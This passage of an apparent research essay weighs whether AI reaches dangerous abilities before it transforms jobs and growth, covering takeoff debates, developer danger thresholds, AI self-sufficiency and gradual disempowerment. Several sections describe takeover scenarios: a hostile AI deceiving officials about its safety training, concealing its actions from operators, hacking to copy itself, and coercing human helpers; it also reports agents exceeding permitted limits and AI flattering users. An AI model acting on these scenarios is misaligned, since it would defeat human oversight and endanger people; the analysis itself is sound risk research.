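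A calculation based on code output gives a similar lower bound. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's total output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

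A doubling with people in charge is still far from PASTA. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. People also disagree about whether a doubling is already dangerous. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A few days later, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the policy's threshold for automated research.

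AI agents have done less well on tests of finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic has since released better models. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on its own work tasks. Epoch does research on AI, and the six included the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

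Results outside AI research are also uneven. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards) solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But in Anthropic's trial with teams of experts, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, yet Anthropic found it bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. These results fit Ord's distinction better than Karnofsky's order or Erdil and Barnett's, because AI is better at the parts of research that a computer can check than at those that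 need judgement.

### Paid remote work

If AI were mastering research while staying bad at ordinary jobs, it should do poorly on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built this benchmark from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to data analysis. The projects took people 29 hours on average, and the median price was $200. Three human evaluators compare the AI system's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and vote on whether it is at least as good. If it is, the project counts as automated. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

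When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best AI system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In the 10 November ranking, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The next best model, Opus 5.5, completed 21.3%, so the latest jump comes from a single model. The Center for AI Safety says the score has been doubling every three months and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score can double at most once more, since it cannot exceed 100%.

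Some of the increase came from a better setup. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests used stronger agent software and a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If it spent all of this every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the roughly $580 that clients paid for the average project. At the same budget, a 41.3% success rate would cut this to about $360, plus the client's cost of checking which results are acceptable.

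That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D model. The same weakness would matter in research, where an AI scientist has to detect errors in its own results.

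The index also supports Karnofsky's warning against judging difficulty by human standards. The AI systems did no worse on projects that took professionals longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes where a person would need hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The index leaves out conversations with clients and projects that last for months, so a score of 41% on its projects doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. But it shows AI improving quickly at ordinary computer work in the same year that it began to speed up AI research, and the same models do both. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter for equipment sales reps and read the public agendas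 of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This took planning, searching and persistence, which are also useful to a scientist, as Erdil and Barnett predicted.

This doesn't refute Karnofsky, because the two sides are partly talking about different workers. Erdil and Barnett say that AI able to do research could do most other jobs. Karnofsky says that people stay employable as long as they can do at least one job that machines can't. Designers and IT staff could lose their work before AI can replace scientists, as Erdil and Barnett expect, and still earn a living as carers or cleaners after PASTA arrives.

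### Robots

How long care and cleaning jobs remain available to people depends on progress in robotics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places not set up for them, such as an ordinary kitchen. Self-driving vehicles are the exception, having reached mass deployment with promising early safety records. Karnofsky's truck drivers may therefore lose their jobs well before carers do, and might move into care work.

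The gap may be narrowing, however. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at controlling physical robots, even at tasks it was not specifically trained for. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the company showed robots controlled by the model solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. Anthropic also reports that the model outperformed other leading models, and most AI systems built specifically to control robots, on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot.

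These are a developer's claims about its own product, and neither a chosen video nor a simulation is much evidence of how well a robot would wash a frail patient who doesn't want to be touched. But Karnofsky's argument that research would be automated first assumes that robots improve more slowly than software. If a general model can learn to control a robot without special training, much of carers' and cleaners' work could become automatable soon after research does, or even before it. Firms would still have to build enough robots and make them cheaper than the workers they replace.

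## Could AI threaten humanity before it changes the economy?

If AI can do research before it can do care work, people may still have jobs when the larger dangers arrive. The economy might not even be growing faster by then. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that humanity could well pass a point of no return before world output accelerates.

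By "point of no return" Kokotajlo means the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. It would probably come before the catastrophe. It might be the day a hostile AI system is deployed, the day its training ends, or a time years earlier when weaker systems had made the problem too hard to fix. He expects people to lose influence gradually. They could therefore pass the point of no return before any AI system reaches the existential-risk threshold, if they can no longer stop someone from building one that does.

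### Separate causes and separate delays

Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of AI progress. Each requires its own set of AI abilities and follows them after its own delay. The two events would come at about the same time only if both sets of abilities arrived together and the delays were similar. He thinks anyone who expects this should explain why.

The same models now write software, complete freelance projects and help with AI research, which is one reason to expect different abilities to tend to arrive together. Kokotajlo argues that if all the important skills are closely related, AI would go quickly from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply. A takeover could then happen before firms had time to use the technology. If the skills are not closely related, either a takeover or economic change could come first.

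This is a good argument against using growth as a warning sign for danger, but it doesn't establish that the danger comes first. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return, and he uses specific scenarios to argue that the point of no return would come first.

### How the danger could come first

AI might become good at politics or war before it is good at most jobs. AI often learns skills in an unexpected order, as Moravec's paradox illustrates, and gaining power may take fewer skills than running an economy. An AI adviser that secretly steered a ruling party would have to plan well and understand people, but it wouldn't need manual skills such as bricklaying. It could also act sooner, because power can change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. To speed up the whole economy, firms have to design and test products, build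 factories and compete with established rivals.

Kokotajlo points out that a hostile AI system only has to neutralise the people who would stop it, since delay would then help it, so it might not need to seize power. For example, it could assure officials that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. When he wrote, those people were a small group of researchers and bloggers, and many respected experts already disagreed with them. Neutralising them would be harder now that AI risk is a mainstream political subject. AI persuasion tools could also cause harm without any hostile plan, by making it much harder for people to reason together about AI risk.

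Cost could also separate the two events. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI system costs $10,000 per hour of thought. If it works as fast as a person, it caps wages at $10,000 an hour, so ordinary workers wouldn't notice it. But a government could run it around the clock for about $88 million a year. The price would have to halve about nine times to reach $20 an hour. That would take about 22 years if it halved every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for hardware prices. If it halved every three months, it would take a little over two years.

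The evidence so far counts against this scenario. The Remote Labor Index results suggest that the best public models are already cheap enough to compete for some ordinary work. But a developer could still spend far more on a system for its own use.

In a cold war between superpowers, governments might also keep most of the best AI research off the market, in which case it would do little for growth. AI companies already use their most capable models internally before releasing them, but have strong commercial reasons to sell them soon afterwards. Hoarding on the scale Kokotajlo imagines would probably require governments to take control.

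It may also be easier to cause a catastrophe than to speed up growth. Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. That number is doubtful because only nine states have nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether even a full nuclear war would kill everyone. But Jones's weak links give a good economic reason why growth would be harder, since machines would have to take over nearly all of the links to speed it up, while a disaster might require only one to fail.

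Finally, AI that could speed up growth might arrive before dangerous AI but not change the economy until after it. If AI research tools improve one another quickly, someone may build a dangerous system while firms are still installing the earlier, useful ones.

Kokotajlo argues that having several scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. Five independent scenarios with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one happening. But these scenarios are not independent, because several require AI that can plan and deceive, so the true figure would probably be lower.

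One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so growth should accelerate first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might well include enough to bring about a point of no return. The 30% is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Anthropic's extreme scenario pairs the same figure with very rapid growth. AI will probably still be profitable before it is dangerous, because it has so many more useful applications, but an industry can be very profitable without changing world growth much.

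### European conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the world's oceans. Nobody in 1000 could have known which culture would come to dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and people elsewhere could do little about it. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world output began to grow much faster only around 1850. If AI's effects resemble the Industrial Revolution but unfold 10 to 100 times faster, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

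A commenter on the essay objected that growth had already picked up by 1700. According to the Maddison Project, which collects historical economic data, the population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards. It then grew by 0.39% a year until 1700 and by 0.76% a year until 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought. The figures for Spain support him better. Spain conquered much of the Americas, yet its population growth rose only from 0.11% a year before 1500 to 0.13% over the next two centuries. Population is only a rough guide to output, though.

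The comparison is also weak because European diseases killed a large share of the people in the Americas, an advantage an AI system would lack unless it created one. Kokotajlo can't find a clear historical equivalent of an AI system that turns against its makers, and he warns against relying heavily on the analogy. A technological lead can let a group take power long before it makes the world rich, but one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

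### Christiano's slow takeoff

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects weaker AI to radically transform the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. He calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than past world economic growth.

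Christiano gave his reasons in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that people will pay a great deal to use. If a company can raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits. Investors seeking those profits should therefore fund the weaker system first. Christiano adds that companies adopt today's AI slowly but will adopt very powerful AI quickly, and that the speed for AI of intermediate ability should be somewhere in between.

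Even a slow takeoff could be abrupt. In an example from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is simply what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI output triples every year. If people always produce 100 units, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
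| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, yet growth rises from 7% to 100% in three years.

If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI was producing an eighth as much as people. AI would have raised total output by only about an eighth over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast. In this example, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly threefold annual growth in AI output.

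Christiano's forecast could also come true too late to help. In the $10,000-an-hour scenario, the system overcomes its opponents while it is still too expensive to transform the economy. Output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicts, but people have already passed the point of no return.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about *Takeoff Speeds* in an online chat in September 2021, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky defended his forecast that economic growth would stay ordinary until humanity suddenly went extinct, partly by arguing that small improvements in a technology can have enormous effects.

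His analogy is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. AI that improves itself might have a similar tipping point, and so might deception. A hostile AI system that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted, while one that could hide everything would act.

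Yudkowsky also cited chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours but who have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will make every AI system as useful as they can. This is a good reason to expect profitable systems along the way, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's narrower point that a small change in design can produce a much more general mind.

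Yudkowsky's other main reason was regulation. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. A company might develop a truly self-driving car and then destroy the world with the same technology before regulators approved the car. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that governments everywhere were unlikely to block all of this. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that rules keeping AI out of housing probably wouldn't stop safety researchers from using it, so strong AI could help them without making everybody rich.

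### How the predictions look in late 2026

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the years before dangerous AI, Christiano made the more specific predictions. He expected coding assistants to improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming, spending on AI research to reach trillions of dollars, and Google and its peers to make up 10–20% of the American economy. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe.

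Yudkowsky said that this level of investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected bureaucracy to keep AI from adding much to output, and thought the fatal system might be an unusual prototype outside the main commercial line of development. A year of 10% growth caused by AI wouldn't refute his view, but he agreed that it would favour Christiano's.

So far, the AI industry has developed more as Christiano expected. Models have improved through a long series of commercial releases, and investment has grown greatly, though not yet to the scale he described. He also predicted a stage at which AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is close to the speedup he predicted, but at one company rather than across the field.

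World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, which does not yet test either man's forecast. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until the world is about to end, and Christiano expects it until AI is considerably more powerful. Yudkowsky's explanation of slow growth would also apply if AI never became dangerous. This made it hard for the two men to find a bet, because Yudkowsky could win only once the world was ending.

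However, the sooner people expect powerful AI, the more reason they have to favour Kokotajlo's forecast of a fast takeoff over Christiano's forecast of a slow one. If AI powerful enough to double world output in a year arrives at the start of 2031, a slow takeoff would require output to grow by an average of 19% a year from 2027 at the latest. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano has said that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI arrived within ten years. Christiano once put the overall chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, while Kokotajlo put it at 70%, or about 85% if takeoff speed is defined by output.

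Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies is a much better guide to AI's economic effect than world output. By that measure, the effect was large well before any obvious point of no return. Investors can revalue a company in a day, while it takes years to build the factories and data centres that raise output. AI could therefore transform the stock market first, threaten humanity next and speed up economic growth last.

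### Misuse needs less than takeover

Many of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve AI systems with their own goals. To take over, such a system would have to hide its intentions, make long-term plans and hold on to power against opposition. It might also need machines that could keep the economy running without people.

Misuse requires much less of AI. If people supply the goal, the money and the plan, AI has to supply only the skills they lack, and it needn't be able to run a company or replace a single worker. In some of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people using AI cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose, or a company or government uses AI tools to defeat those who want more caution.

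But AI that helps with a single skill may not be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group has a 10% chance of completing each one. The group's chance of success is one in 10,000. AI that raises the chance for one step to 90% makes success nine times as likely, but still less than one in 1,000. With the same help on three steps, the chance is about 7%. The steps that AI can't help with are bottlenecks here too, and they protect people. Most attacks would fall far short of causing extinction even if they succeeded.

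### The developers' danger thresholds

AI companies now test their models for some of these skills. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. The company moved tests into isolated environments and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

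On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". The Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A Korean account of the announcement, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra에 대한* (2026), explains that a skilled researcher can need weeks to find one unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser, and about as long again to turn it into a working attack. Astra can do this work without a person directing each step.

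Astra therefore reached its developer's highest danger level for cyberattacks while unemployment and growth were still ordinary. This fits Kokotajlo's view that some dangerous skills can arrive before AI changes the economy. It also fits part of Christiano's view, because the skill came from a commercial line of models that had been improving at both coding and hacking and had reached a lower danger level first.

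The rating doesn't mean that Astra could end humanity, because even if a cyberattack shut down hospitals and power grids and killed many people, the survivors could repair the damage. An attack would threaten everyone only if it led to something worse, such as a nuclear war. Hacking would be more useful for a takeover, because an AI system could use it to steal money and computing power or to copy itself onto other machines. The system would also need a motive and other skills, which OpenAI's cyber rating doesn't measure. AI agents acted outside their permitted limits in 2026, and OpenAI's models caused one incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved.

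In 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its separate threshold for novel ones. Novel weapons matter more for extinction because a new pathogen could be both deadlier and harder to stop, while governments have had decades to prepare for known weapons. Known weapons could still kill a very large number of people, so Anthropic's finding is stronger evidence of a risk of mass killing than of a risk to humanity's survival.

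Both companies judged their own products against thresholds they had written. A cautious company could announce that a model has crossed a threshold before the evidence is conclusive, but extra safeguards are expensive, which gives the company a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it.

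## Does human control last as long as human work is needed?

If AI killed everyone today, it would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, repair the machines and make the chips. One might therefore expect human extinction to come only after machines had taken over most jobs. A second argument is that permanent job losses would come first and could then reduce people's influence, since governments and firms pay attention to people partly because they need their work.

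### What AI still needs people for

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers the physical infrastructure as well as the AI systems. As she explains in the post, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, machines would have to do the following without any human labour:

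- run and repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips
- mine high-purity quartz and turn it into silicon wafers
- etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light
- construct new data centres and power plants
- build and maintain the robots that do the physical work
- find substitutes when a material or energy source runs out, which would eventually require new science

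Durable unemployment has different requirements from AI self-sufficiency. Machines operating without people would not need childcare, nursing or haircuts, so carers could still have jobs when AI became self-sufficient. Cost also matters less for self-sufficiency, because a robot too expensive to replace an electrician could still keep a data centre running if there were no electricians left.

The robots would still have to do more work than it takes to replace them. Suppose building and maintaining one robot takes 2,000 hours of robot labour, including its share of the work in mines and factories. If robots wear out after 1,000 hours, their numbers will shrink until none are left, but if they last 5,000 hours, they can multiply.

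AI could also keep needing some people long after most had become unemployable. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be only 1% of the world's population. If firms needed those people and could replace everyone else, AI would not be self-sufficient even though almost nobody would have work.

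Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. He doubts that robots will soon work for years without expensive repairs or match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

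Cotra replies that robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies. AI companies badly need more chips, so someone will have a strong reason to train AI on what the factory workers know. Sufficiently intelligent AI could also work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots without special training would support her view if it holds up outside demonstrations, but it isn't evidence that robots' hands and motors will last.

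Lee expects firms to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Someone might have to be at a mine in Chile, for example, to do the few things its machines can't. These leftover tasks would keep AI dependent on people and keep some people employed. If Lee is right, self-sufficient AI and the end of all human employment would both come late, but mass unemployment could come much earlier.

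### Taking control while people still work

AI's dependence on human workers doesn't guarantee that people stay in control. Slaves and serfs did essential work for centuries without controlling the societies that relied on them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. Lee can imagine AI making a society's major decisions and directing people through earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything those people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

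An AI system in this position would need enough people to cooperate, whether for pay, through deception or under threat. This gets easier as the number it needs falls. Cotra is especially concerned about the point at which a few thousand people would be enough, because AI might find that many willing helpers or coerce that many people into helping.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that people who had lost control to AI would probably never regain it, so the AI would have no need to hurry. It could employ human workers for decades while it built robots to replace them. In that case, people would lose control while most still had jobs, and extinction, if it happened at all, would come much later.

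Some routes to extinction don't require AI to survive either. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues that extinction would be harder to cause than many people believe. According to The Sociable, his team's report lists four requirements for AI: the objective of causing extinction, access to critical physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* quotes him as saying that a plan would fail if any were missing.

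The last requirement is convincing for a pandemic. A pathogen that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive, and AI would have to keep working to find and kill them. The requirement is less convincing for another of Vermeer's scenarios, in which AI releases a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases. Once released, the gases could keep heating the Earth after every machine had stopped, and people who didn't know the purpose could do much of the work of making them. The requirement also assumes that whoever causes the catastrophe wants AI to outlast humanity, but a person using AI to commit mass murder might not care.

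The need for human labour therefore delays the deliberate extermination of humanity by AI that wants to survive, but not a loss of control. Even the extermination could come before carers lose their jobs.

### How people could lose power along with their work

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society because it stops needing them. No AI system has to seek power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said this could happen even if every AI system faithfully served whoever operated it. The process has several steps:

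1. Competition forces firms to replace people. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that still lets a human operate will look irresponsible, even to people who would like surgeons to keep their jobs.
2. Educating people stops paying off, so investors and governments put their money into machines.
3. States lose a reason to share power. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because free, educated people made their countries rich and strong. If machines supply the output and fight the wars, a government can neglect its citizens without falling behind its rivals.
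4. Citizens who live on state payments have the time and the motive to campaign for larger ones. This makes politics less stable and gives governments a new reason to limit their influence.
5. Machines produce more of the culture. In the past, groups with sufficiently harmful beliefs tended to die out or lose to others. An automated economy could keep growing even if its culture came to treat human beings as a waste of resources.

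Duvenaud expects the slow weakening of human control to end in a faster loss of power, such as a coup after a government has automated much of its army. But he thinks ordinary competitive pressures could be enough to end human control without a coup.

In this account, displacement comes before the loss of control and helps to cause it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same order, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that displacement and loss of control are still separate thresholds, since AI could take over people's tasks while people kept the power to reverse the change.

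### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A government that gets its money from oil wells gains little from having educated, productive citizens, and many such governments neglect them. AI could give every government and large company the same incentive to neglect people. The incentive might be stronger than with oil, because oil still takes some workers to extract and eventually runs out. In this account, a small group of people keeps power and everyone else loses it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that eventually nobody may be in control.

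Oil states have turned out very differently, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026) uses the same analogy to argue for a tax on AI use. It claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with such low child mortality.

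Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests Oman's rulers spent on welfare because they faced a credible threat of revolt. So people may still have some power over a government that doesn't need their labour. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to take this power away. That would require machines that can do the work of police and soldiers, who are a small share of all workers. A government could therefore escape the threat of revolt well before AI caused mass unemployment.

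### Can people keep power without working?

Pensioners don't work, yet governments are careful not to upset them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, says more generally that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But pensioners live in societies that depend on workers, who want pensions themselves one day. It is much less clear what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

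*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their votes and formal authority while automated processes determine what happens. In this scenario, officials see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then get worse at making and challenging decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. The paper doesn't show how likely this is.

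Norway is the best example of institutions that have withstood the oil curse. It had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Yet oil provides only about 30% of Norway's government revenue, so the state still needs its taxpayers. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, which is easier than surviving an economy that doesn't need its citizens' work.

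This is why Drago and Laine want countries to strengthen their democracies before AGI arrives. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, they also argue for spreading ownership of AI widely instead of relying on a basic income, which would leave people dependent on governments that didn't need them.

Davidson's criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* centres on ownership. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. Davidson accepts that most people own little capital and could lose their power. But he doesn't see why the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would lose theirs, unless AI was misaligned.

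Duvenaud, quoted in Wiblin's introduction to the interview, answers that England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example shows that owners can fall behind, but the people who overtook the aristocrats were also human, so it doesn't explain how wealth would pass from people to machines.

Davidson adds that aligned AI would warn leaders if they were about to lose control, and that perhaps only a few dozen people would have to cooperate to prevent it. Duvenaud calls good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope. But he notes people can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also keep the best AI for themselves and give citizens versions that refuse to help organise against them.

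Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The version he finds most plausible involves AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. In it, people choose AI systems that flatter them and that play down long-term risks, while more and more resources go to things of no value to humans. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the concentration of economic power and the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very harmful.

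If extreme concentration of power is the more likely result, mass unemployment might never lead to an existential catastrophe in the sense of humanity losing control, because a few people would still be in charge, however badly everyone else lived. Whether that counts as a permanent loss of human control depends partly on the definition.

### Resistance, and influence lost on the job

Davidson also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as organised opposition. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause political upheaval before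 the technology arrives. Workers might strike or vote against automation while most of them still had jobs.

This makes people less likely to lose power smoothly, but it doesn't make them safe. Opposition could slow automation, or it could lead a frightened government to automate its police sooner. Duvenaud's fourth step already assumes that political pressure from citizens gives governments a reason to limit citizens' influence.

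People could also lose influence while they are still employed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important decisions could become less aligned with what people want without anyone losing a job. A ministry might keep all its officials while AI drafted nearly every law they approved. Gradual disempowerment could then be well advanced before mass displacement began.

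## What have jobs and growth shown so far, and how much do deployment delays explain?

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share of freelance projects that the best AI system could complete rose from 2.5% to 41%. Unemployment may not have risen because AI still lacks abilities that most jobs require, or because firms are slow to use the abilities it has. If firms are the obstacle, unemployment could rise a lot without any further improvement in AI.

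### Lower unemployment without more people in work

The unemployment rate fell without a rise in employment. The labour force, meaning people working or looking for work, shrank by about 1.04 million over the year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so the number in work must have fallen slightly too. A separate survey of employers shows job growth, averaging 67,000 a month over the previous year. But in November employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

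Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration as the reasons for the smaller labour force, rather than to AI making some people unemployable. Other figures support this explanation. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million. Only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them, and that number also fell.

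The closest official measure of durable unemployment is the number of people who have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. In November it was 1.9 million, or about 1.1% of the labour force. Even if AI had caused every case, this would be far from mass unemployment.

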